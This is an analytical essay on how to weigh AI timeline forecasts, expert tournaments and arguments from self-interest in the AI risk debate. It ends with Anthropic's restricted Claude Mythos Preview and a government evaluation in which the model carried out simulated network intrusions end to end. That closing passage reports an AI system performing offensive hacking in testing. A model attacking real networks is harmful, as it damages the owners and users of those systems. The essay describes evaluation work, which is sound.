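Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of AI for Open Philanthropy and traced many famous predictions to their original sources. He puts the peak of hype between 1956 and 1973. Some predictions from that period were indeed optimistic. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines and causing an "explosive development in science". In 1967 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

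Other predictions were less bold than later accounts suggest. People still quote Herbert Simon's 1960 claim that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, Simon wrote that men would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with people face to face. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have meant human-level machines. That conclusion is doubtful, because people can have a comparative advantage even in a job that machines do better, if the machines' lead is larger in other jobs. But the passage shows that Simon didn't expect machines to take over all work by 1980.

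The most dramatic quotation of the period may be an invention. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". Minsky vehemently denied saying it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a Stanford robot could roam the moon for months, although the robot could barely travel down a straight corridor.

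Sceptics are also quoted carelessly. In a 1965 report attacking the AI research of the day, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus often said that something was impossible for a "digital computer", but he made clear elsewhere in the report that he meant a computer programmed with the methods then in use. Citing a modern chatbot as proof that he was wrong overlooks that qualification. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak, but after reading it he thought its criticisms were largely correct and for roughly the right reasons.

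Not all AI researchers shared Simon's and Minsky's hopes. The earliest known survey of experts, from 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The largest group has not been proved wrong. After about 1973, few experts expected human-level AI in the medium term. The boom of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of that boom, to warn their colleagues against overselling. So the claim that experts have been promising AGI in twenty years ever since the 1950s is untrue for much of the period.

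### Always twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) took 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, reduced each to a single date, and measured how far ahead it lay. Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

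Four years later, Grace (2016) reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the comparison rested on a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had thought the column recorded whether the person was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority. An expert who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and some people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by profession. Of the predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% of those by futurists and 27% of those by other AI researchers. Another 23% of the predictions by other AI researchers were for more than 75 years ahead.

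Forecasters do tend to say "about twenty years", but the tendency is strongest among enthusiasts, whom the collection also overrepresents. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, and the people one transhumanist interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Anyone who cites the 2012 paper to show that AI experts predict no better than amateurs is repeating an error that the paper's authors have acknowledged.

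Their theoretical argument doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Experts judge well when they soon find out whether they were right, as chess players do, but nobody has had such feedback on predicting when a machine that doesn't yet exist will arrive.

### A discount on dates

If people predict AGI in twenty years whatever the decade, they are about as likely to say so when it is false as when it is true, so the prediction should barely change a listener's estimate. The record therefore supports discounting confident dates, but that doesn't simply mean expecting AGI later. Armstrong and Sotala recommend much greater uncertainty, and a listener who spreads probability over more years has to put some of it on early ones. The discount also applies to a sceptic who is sure that AGI is at least fifty years away, since the sceptic has had no more feedback than I. J. Good had.

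The record of past predictions gives very little support to the conclusion that AGI will never come. Even if AGI is coming eventually, people who doubt a predicted date will be right every time one passes without it. Suppose that AGI, if it is possible at all, had a 20% chance of arriving by 1990. Its absence in 1990 was then 80% likely if AGI is possible and certain if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.8, or 1.25, which is very weak evidence for impossibility. The same absence did show that Good's guess of 1978 was wrong.

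Lists of failed predictions also make forecasters as a group look more reckless than they were. A list made in 2012 could include only predictions whose dates had already passed, so it was made up of optimists, without anyone who had predicted 2050.

### Two misses, as their authors put them

Sceptics often cite Hinton's prediction about radiologists. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, then added that it might take ten. People who repeat the claim usually leave out the ten years, and often say he predicted that radiologists would be out of work. Even the full prediction was badly wrong. Ten years have now passed, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Software reads some kinds of scan very well, but radiologists also do a lot of other work.

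People worried about AI risk also cite a prediction by LeCun. On Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that everyone knows an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. His defenders reply that a correct answer in words isn't the same as understanding the physical world, and that later models also learn from images. The first reply may be sound, but it makes the prediction much harder to test.

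Both men were overconfident, in opposite directions. Hinton was wrong largely about how fast hospitals would change. This supports the earlier suspicion that his expertise covers networks better than institutions, and it is a reason to distrust his timelines. LeCun was wrong about what networks can learn, which is his own field, and this weakens his case that language models are a dead end. Neither mistake has much to do with whether people could control a machine cleverer than themselves. LeCun's does slightly weaken his argument that they could, because it rests on guardrails and on a forecast that progress will be gradual.

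### How much one miss is worth

A critic who goes looking for a mistake will nearly always find one. Suppose that a good forecaster is right nine times in ten, a poor one is right six times in ten, and each has made twenty independent predictions. The chance of finding at least one miss is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

for the good forecaster and almost 100% for the poor one. Producing a miss therefore favours "poor forecaster" over "good forecaster" by a ratio of only 1/0.88, or about 1.14. If the critic had instead picked one prediction at random and it turned out wrong, the ratio would be 0.4/0.1, or 4. The same mistake counts for much more when nobody has hunted for it.

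Correct predictions need the same caution. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recommends Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of a scenario discussed below, because of a 2021 blog post in which he predicted the following five years. It says "He got it all right", but then lists exceptions. American limits on chip exports and AI's victory over people at the board game Diplomacy both happened about two years earlier than he had predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected didn't materialise. His record is still impressive, but many people were writing about the future of AI in 2021, and the one who did best was bound to become better known than the rest.

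Admirers can quote only the predictions a person got right, and opponents only the ones that failed, so the remedy is to grade everything the person predicted. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for an essay that forecast AGI by 2027. It marks three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The grader also stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

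Predictions can be graded more fairly when they include probabilities. *2025 in AI predictions* collects many forecasts for that year. Elon Musk had said that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human by then. The collection rates this as mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Aidan McLau had put a 60% chance on one of OpenAI's reasoning models solving a Millennium Prize problem, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, but none did. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is wrong on four in ten such predictions, so this miss is weak evidence about McLau's credibility without his other predictions. It is harder to say how wrong Musk was, because "probably" could mean anything from 51% to 95%.

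Sceptics can also put their predictions on record in advance. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) explains that its writer had looked forward to gloating at Christmas 2027, but realised that this wouldn't count without a public prediction beforehand. It predicts, among other things, that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" and that "nothing particularly scary happens". Publishing these predictions was right, but they are worded so loosely that a determined sceptic and a determined worrier could both claim victory.

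### The tournament of 2022

The best systematic evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute paid 169 superforecasters and experts for accuracy and for persuading one another. As it reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI, with medians of 3% and 0.38%.

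Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. The format may partly explain this. One participant said in the comments at Astral Codex Ten that the organisers had wrongly counted him as a superforecaster, and that only about a third of his group joined in the discussion. About half of the experts dropped out. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a philanthropic movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' median forecast therefore does not represent everyone who works on these subjects.

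By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The last column divides the experts' figure by the superforecasters'.

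| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But the four outcomes aren't independent, because faster progress in language models raised all of them. The true ratio may not be much above the 2 to 4 that a single row gives.

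Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts did better on AI but had no advantage on other topics, and the results on climate technology suggest one reason. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Experts also expected nearly twice as much carbon capture as superforecasters did, and the actual amount was a small fraction of either forecast. If specialists tend to expect rapid progress in technologies they know well, they will seem insightful only when progress is rapid. The AI results alone therefore can't show whether the experts had real insight or just this tendency.

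Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than two crude rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's.

Experts seem to have kept underestimating AI progress. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert on its newer panel was again expecting too little. But forecasters sometimes expect too much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses forecasts for 2025 that overshot. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares older forecasts with outcomes and finds errors in both directions, so a debater can accurately quote an example of either. AI could write simple sorting programs in Python in 2021, five years earlier than forecast, but when the article was published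 no robot could fold laundry as well as the best humans, which had been forecast for 2021.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI's progress to the end of 2027 in great detail. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, so such a scenario is not quite a forecast. Co-author Eli Lifland acknowledged this trade-off on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). He said that the team had wanted the story to be as plausible as that level of detail allowed, and that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

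In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace held, an event that the scenario places at the end of 2027, about 32 months after its publication, would instead come about 49 months after it (32/0.65), in the middle of 2029. Sceptics can fairly say that the scenario ran too fast, while people worried about AI risk can fairly reply that an error of about eighteen months would be small for a forecast of this kind.

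The 65% is an average over different kinds of items. The lowest score was for uplift, the amount by which AI tools speed up people's work. Soon after the scenario came out, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which such tools slowed programmers down. The AI Futures Project then decided that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high and that uplift had only reached that level by the end of the year. One of the graders explained in a comment at the newsletter Second Thoughts that the low score comes mostly from that mistaken starting point and much less from slow progress since. The grader added that the leading AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario, by a wider margin than at the time of the grading.

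Authors who grade their own predictions may be lenient. Here they published the predictions before the grades, so anyone who suspects leniency can grade the predictions again.

### From benchmarks to extinction

The tournament was partly designed to test whether people who forecast AI's abilities well deserve more trust when they estimate the risk of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters who were more accurate on the 38 questions were not consistently more or less worried about long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about these risks were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

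This is weaker than proof that no connection exists. Many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and a score based on 38 of them contains a lot of luck, which hides real correlations. The usual correction is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects skill. If it were a quarter, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as 0.1, too small to distinguish from zero among 169 people. But the result rules out a strong connection, so good scores on near-term questions are not enough on their own to make someone a credible authority on extinction.

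Karger and colleagues also found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, a result sceptics may welcome. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when their forecasts won't soon be tested. That may be so, but the data also fit another explanation. The usual argument that AI could cause human extinction concerns what happens after machines surpass people, so someone who sincerely believes it would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

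The institute also noted that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. This is poor evidence about the risk. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose opinions are near the middle of a group will guess the group's opinions well.

Accuracy about near-term AI progress should carry over to forecasts of long-term risk on the question of timing, because AI that arrives sooner has more time to do harm this century. When the superforecasters had to suppose that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100, to about 1%. They therefore have reason to worry more, since they underestimated how fast AI would progress. But 1% is still below the experts' 3%, so the rest of the gap must come from beliefs about something other than when AI will arrive.

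Even predicting AGI dates from benchmarks is uncertain. Epoch AI observes that someone may expect AGI late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to AGI. Such a person could be right about either the scores in the table above or AGI and wrong about the other. No score yet covers alignment, the part of the argument that matters most for extinction. A reader commented on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that nobody can grade the claim that a model "was aligned", meaning it had the goals its makers intended, until something goes properly wrong.

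Debaters often accuse opponents of being wrong about both AI timelines and the level of risk. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a critic says Open Philanthropy had bad timelines and bad estimates of the chance of ruin from superintelligence. Events can show that a timeline was wrong, but they have not yet tested the estimates of ruin, so evidence of bad timelines shouldn't count as evidence that both were bad. The critic did ask readers to refute the charge before building a larger case on it, which most people don't do before saying that somebody was wrong.

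Past forecasts are of little use in judging predictions that look as far ahead as these. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes an attempt to learn from past forecasting exercises that looked at least ten years ahead. Most of the forecasts were too vague to score, few stated how confident the forecasters were, and there was usually no simple baseline to compare them with. There is therefore no good evidence that anyone can make such forecasts well, and little evidence that it can't be done.

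A better test is to ask both sides beforehand which near-term events would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people, some of whom put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and others at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. The original tournament also has questions due to be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

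## Arguments from interest and motive

Nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, so listeners often ask what each speaker stands to gain. Goldman counted interests and biases among his five kinds of evidence for judging experts, and both are common in the AI debate. Company heads sell the technology they warn about. Some researchers earn their living by studying its dangers, and some investors who call those dangers imaginary own shares in companies that new laws would restrain. Anyone who points this out is making an ad hominem argument, and whether it is a good one depends on what they conclude from it.

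### Kinds of personal attack

Walton, in *Ad Hominem Arguments*, sorts personal attacks into five types: abusive, circumstantial, bias, poisoning the well and tu quoque ("you too"). Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, says textbooks use "circumstantial" for charges of self-interest or dogmatic bias, but Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, keep it for charges of inconsistency. Their usage is more helpful because it separates the charge that a person's position clashes with the rest of their life from the opposite charge of bias, that the position fits that life too well.

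Abusive attacks target the opponent's character or intellect. LeCun made one when he called Amodei "deluded". Alexander, on the other side of the debate, came close when he called Pinker's writing on AI, though not Pinker himself, "dishonorable". Such attacks are sometimes relevant. Krabbe and Walton point out that courts let lawyers ask about a witness's past convictions.

The circumstantial type appears in *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen's June 2023 essay on the website of his investment firm, a16z. Some people who warn about AI also build and fund it, and Andreessen told his readers to "watch their actions, not their words". Jacob Coxon, who resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026, complained of the same mismatch. In posts quoted in the International Business Times article *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes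 but are "locked in a race to get there first". Andreessen inferred that the builders don't mean what they say, while Coxon inferred that they are behaving recklessly. Readers can't tell from the inconsistency alone which of them is right.

LeCun's reply to Tegmark in 2023 was a tu quoque, because he answered a hint about lobbying with an accusation of lobbying. Krabbe and Walton think such replies can be reasonable, but warn that they often turn a discussion into a quarrel.

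Tegmark's hint was itself a charge of bias against a Meta employee. Andreessen made the same charge against AI safety researchers, who he said "are paid to be doomers". He added that their statements "should be processed appropriately", which comes close to poisoning the well, the claim that nothing a person says on a subject can be trusted. Being paid to study a danger does not disqualify someone from describing it, since people can learn about earthquakes from seismologists, who are paid to study them.

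Coxon's posts could poison the well in the other direction. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. This is legitimate evidence as a report of what he had heard. But if a listener assumes that insiders are always honest when they warn and only being tactful when they reassure, nothing an insider says can count as evidence against the danger.

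Guilt by association works in a similar way. *AI Risks* and Andreessen's essay come from very different camps, yet both link worry about AI to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud. His fraud against his customers is not evidence about neural networks. *AI Risks* also brings up Elon Musk's views on who should have children, and a reader objected in the comments that this looked like an attempt to discredit concern about AI by association.

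### Testimony and argument

Doubts about a speaker are a reason to discount the speaker's testimony, but not the speaker's arguments. Fallacy Files, a reference site on logic, gives the example of a celebrity who is paid to endorse a product. The payment can justify disregarding the endorsement entirely, because the audience has only the celebrity's word to go on. An argument can be judged on its merits, regardless of who gains from its acceptance.

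Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, includes the same point in his list of questions for a critic. One question is whether the attack concludes only that the speaker's credibility is open to question, or that the speaker's claim is false. In his example, a parent who smokes tells her child that smoking is unhealthy, and the child replies, "You smoke yourself." The parent's smoking is a fair reason to wonder whether she means what she says, but not a reason to think smoking is safe, particularly if she has just shown the child pictures of diseased lungs.

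A speaker's motives matter when he is giving testimony, as Hinton is when he says that the chance of extinction is 10%. They are irrelevant to Yampolskiy's argument that people can't learn from a catastrophe that kills everyone, because anyone can check the reasoning.

Most arguments about AI contain premises that the audience has to take on trust. If a company argues that its unreleased model is dangerous because the model has found thousands of security flaws, only the company may be able to confirm the number. People with an interest in the conclusion may also leave out evidence against it. A motive is therefore a good reason to check the premises and look for missing evidence, but a critic who does neither has not answered the argument.

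Krabbe and Walton give the example of Wilma, a coal company director who invites a personal attack whatever she says about acid rain. Critics call her biased if she says it is a minor problem, and a hypocrite for working in coal if she says it is a serious one. The head of an AI company is in the same position, because reassurances about AI risk sound like salesmanship, and warnings sound like hypocrisy or, as several critics have argued, a subtler kind of salesmanship.

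They solve this by letting the attack shift the burden of proof onto Wilma without ending the discussion. She can concede that people would expect her to play down acid rain, then point to an independent agency's investigation that reached the same conclusion as hers. Her interest then matters little, because people no longer have to rely on her word.

### What a motive does to the odds

The reliability formula from the discussion of single experts can quantify this. A motive to give the warning raises *a*, the chance that an unreliable expert gives it whether or not it is true. Doubts about competence lower *r*, the chance that the expert is reliable. The figures below are invented, like the earlier ones, and the listener again starts at 5%.

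| Speaker | r | a | Ratio | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would probably give the warning anyway | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 10% |
| The same, and probably unreliable | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.6% |
| Speaks against interest | 0.5 | 0.1 | 11 | 37% |
| Has no reliability at all | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 5% |

Debaters most often get the last row wrong. Completely discrediting a source returns the listener to the prior of 5%, but no lower. To push the probability below that, a critic would have to show that the speaker is more likely to give the warning when it is false than when it is true. A motive to exaggerate doesn't show this, because someone who profits from alarm will give the warning whether or not it is true.

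Suppose a trusted speaker raised a listener's estimate of AI risk from 5% to 37%, and the listener then learned that the speaker was worthless as a source. The estimate should fall back to 5%. People can mistake this drop for evidence that the danger is small, but the listener has only lost a reason for thinking it large. Likewise, exposing an investor's stake in AI companies cancels whatever comfort the investor's reassurance had given, but adds nothing to the case that AI is dangerous.

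### How people respond to an accusation

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, measured how much such accusations affect belief. Their participants, 439 American students and then 199 other American adults, read claims by named scientists. In one, a Dr. Martinez claimed that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. The researchers picked unfamiliar or invented subjects so that nobody would have a firm opinion beforehand. Some claims appeared alone and others with a sentence of criticism. Participants rated each claim on a six-point scale, and the researchers compared the ratings of criticized claims with the average for the same claim without criticism.

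The table gives the effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, the average drop in belief divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Financial conflict of interest | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Fabricated data in this study | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Flaw in the study, such as no control group | 0.44 | 0.39 |
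| Degree from a university with low standards | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Reputation as a sloppy researcher | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The differences among the top four rows were not statistically significant, so alleging a conflict of interest did about as much damage as alleging fraud. The effects in the bottom two rows were not statistically significant either.

Participants were right to lower their belief, because they had little to go on except the scientist's word. Fradera (2018), in *Ad hominem attacks on scientists can be as damaging as critiques*, also observes that their reaction was not strictly illogical. But the relative sizes of the drops in belief are hard to defend. Fabricated data provide no evidence, whereas a consulting contract only makes a favourable result more likely whatever the truth. Sloppiness lowers *r* directly, yet it hardly mattered to participants. People seem much more alert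 to dishonesty than to honest error. This is a poor habit in the AI debate, where even the most honest expert could easily be wrong.

The experiments can't show whether participants went below their priors, because nobody rated the claims without a scientist behind them.

The adult experiment repeated the student one and produced the same pattern. Effects in other research vary more widely. Barnes, Neumann and Draznin-Nagy (2020), in *Source Related Argumentation Found in Science Websites*, cite a review of negative political campaigning with an effect of only 0.04, and an analysis in which source characteristics accounted for 4.5% of the variance in persuasion, which they call small. But 4.5% of the variance corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.43, about the effect found in students. Campaign attacks may have less effect because voters have already heard many of them. If so, someone who has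 followed the AI debate since 2023 may be less swayed by attacks than someone reading about Dr. Martinez for the first time.

Accusations of self-interest are easy to make. Barnes and colleagues report in a 2018 paper that 91% of anti-vaccine websites accuse medical researchers of conflicts of interest.

### People who gave something up to warn

Courts in many countries normally exclude second-hand reports of what somebody said. They make an exception for statements against the speaker's own interest, because people seldom say things that harm themselves unless they believe them. Listeners apply the same reasoning to people who leave AI companies to warn about AI.

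Hinton was 75 when he left Google in 2023 and told interviewers that his age was one of his reasons, so he probably gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have. The greater harm was to his legacy, since he was calling his life's work dangerous.

Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had been there for four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. He said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* contrasts him with earlier leavers, most of whom had cashed out their stock first. It also reports that he still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he could profit if warnings like his raise the value of AI companies, or lose more money if they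 frighten investors away.

The sacrifice is strong evidence that he was sincere, but it isn't enough to put him in the 37% row of the table, which describes a speaker who would hardly ever give the warning if it were false. Giving up the shares rules out greed as an explanation for a false warning, but a person who is honestly mistaken about the danger would make the same sacrifice. With *a* at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the listener ends at 14%.

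The public also hears about the one person who left and not about the thousands who stayed. Suppose that a company has 3,000 employees, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of resigning in alarm even if there is nothing to fear. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 95%

A single resignation is then nearly certain whether or not the danger is real. According to NDTV, a resignation over safety is a stronger signal from Anthropic than from another company, because of Anthropic's reputation for caution. It may instead be a weaker signal, since that reputation attracts people who were already worried when they joined. The silence of those who stayed isn't very informative either, because they have shares to protect.

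What a departing employee claims to have seen also matters. According to the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Coxon quit in alarm at what he saw in three years at the lab. He had spent those three years at two companies, including only four months at Anthropic. Several outlets called him a whistleblower, but he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared what would happen as the race went on. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him as saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." People can assess this argument about incentives without knowing anything about his shares.

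Coxon is a much better witness on what his colleagues believe. He wrote that AI's builders sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. International Business Times reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that he and others believe AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade, a longer period than Coxon's. He also wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Few employers would want a senior employee to say this in public. But his interests are mixed, because his job becomes more important as people worry more about alignment. Together, the two men's statements make it very probable that some people at Anthropic are sincerely afraid, but sincerity does not establish how likely those people are to be right.

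### The charge that warnings serve the companies

Critics have argued since 2023 that AI companies profit from fear of their own products. Andreessen made this argument with a story economists tell about the American prohibition of alcohol. Baptists wanted the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted it because it removed their legal competition. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely worry about AI, and the bootleggers are people who would gain from regulating it, such as executives who want protection from start-ups and from free, open-source models. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the American banking reform of 2010, after which, he says, the largest banks grew even larger.

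This is a serious argument about laws but not about danger, because the bootleggers' profits did not make alcohol harmless. Andreessen acknowledges this in the a16z essay, writing that bootleggers can use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right. He also stretches the term when he says that researchers who receive a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" are probably bootleggers too. A bootlegger makes money from the ban itself, but a university researcher has no product for a ban to protect.

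Andreessen concedes that attacking people's motives is not enough, and turns to the merits. An investor at another firm complains in Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* that Andreessen's only point about the issue itself is that AI can't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive. This is unfair, because Andreessen also asks what observation would show the worriers to be wrong. But he then returns to motives because he considers the worriers' position extreme and unscientific, and if it is, he can refute it without discussing their motives.

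In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering and of damaging start-ups. He did so after Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, published an essay about his fear of what AI was becoming. The accusation can be checked against the laws that Anthropic supports. It had backed SB 53, a California law on the most advanced models, whose heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the law burdens Anthropic and largely spares start-ups. The text of a law is better evidence of whom it favours than a guess about motives, though one law can't prove the company's intentions, and Sacks also objected to state regulation in general.

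Kayser-Bril (2026) makes almost the reverse accusation in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that monitors automated decision-making. He argues that executives talk about future catastrophe to escape regulation of present harms. He notes that Musk and other executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 did not keep to it. That September, Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. Within months, he says, she was pushing to weaken the European Union's AI Act.

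The sequence fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but it could also have happened if the executives were sincere and politicians preferred voluntary rules for other reasons. The broken moratorium is also consistent with sincerity, because the 2023 letter asked for a pause that included all the key developers, and a company could want that while seeing no point in stopping alone. Kayser-Bril also attributes the May 2023 statement on extinction to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Center for AI Safety published it, and many of the scientists who signed had no AI company to protect.

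His best evidence also supports the opposite conclusion. Tobacco companies responded to the threat of regulation by asking for more research, and he observes that even the nuclear industry always minimised the risk or the scale of a catastrophe. He takes the AI companies' different behaviour as a sign of cunning. But if every other industry judged that admitting danger was bad for business, it probably is, and a company that admits danger is speaking at least partly against its interest. Whether *a* is nearer 0.9 or 0.1 for an AI executive depends on which explanation is right, and so far neither side has produced evidence that settles it.

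Evidence for Sacks's charge is often evidence against Kayser-Bril's, so a listener can't treat the two as confirming each other. Sacks thinks the companies want regulation and that fear brings it, while Kayser-Bril thinks they want to avoid regulation and that fear helps them do so. Both could be right if different companies want different things, or if one company welcomes some rules and resists others. *AI Risks* describes American firms asking for regulation at home while lobbying in Europe to exempt their general-purpose models from the strictest rules.

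### Interests on the other side

People who oppose regulation have interests of their own. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that Andreessen wrote the essay in response to a "hysterical freakout" in Washington, where lawmakers were considering rules that could affect those investments. Sacks is also a venture capitalist. LeCun left Meta and co-founded a start-up that is developing an alternative to language models, so he stands to gain if investors believe that language models are a dead end.

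Both camps also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman's role complicates the view that AI companies as a group want to be regulated, since Altman, who runs OpenAI, had signed the statement on extinction.

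A listener who discounts Amodei's warnings because Anthropic might profit from them should discount Andreessen's reassurances by a similar amount. A listener who treats everyone this way ends up close to what they believed before hearing either side. That position is legitimate, but it is far less confident than either camp's. Turning to the people with the least to gain doesn't solve the problem, because they often know the least about the technology.

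### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a general release would be dangerous, and offered it to a limited group of organisations so that they could repair their systems first. Critics called the warning marketing. They had a point about incentives, because saying that a product is too powerful to sell makes it sound impressive, and people without access couldn't check the claim. But if Anthropic had released the model without comment, it would have invited the charge of recklessness.

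The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined the model itself, so the argument no longer rested only on guesses about what Anthropic's managers believed. The institute found that the model was clearly better than earlier models at hacking tasks. In some attempts, it carried out a long simulated attack on a company's network from beginning to end. The institute cautioned that nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the results did not show that the model could break into well-protected ones.

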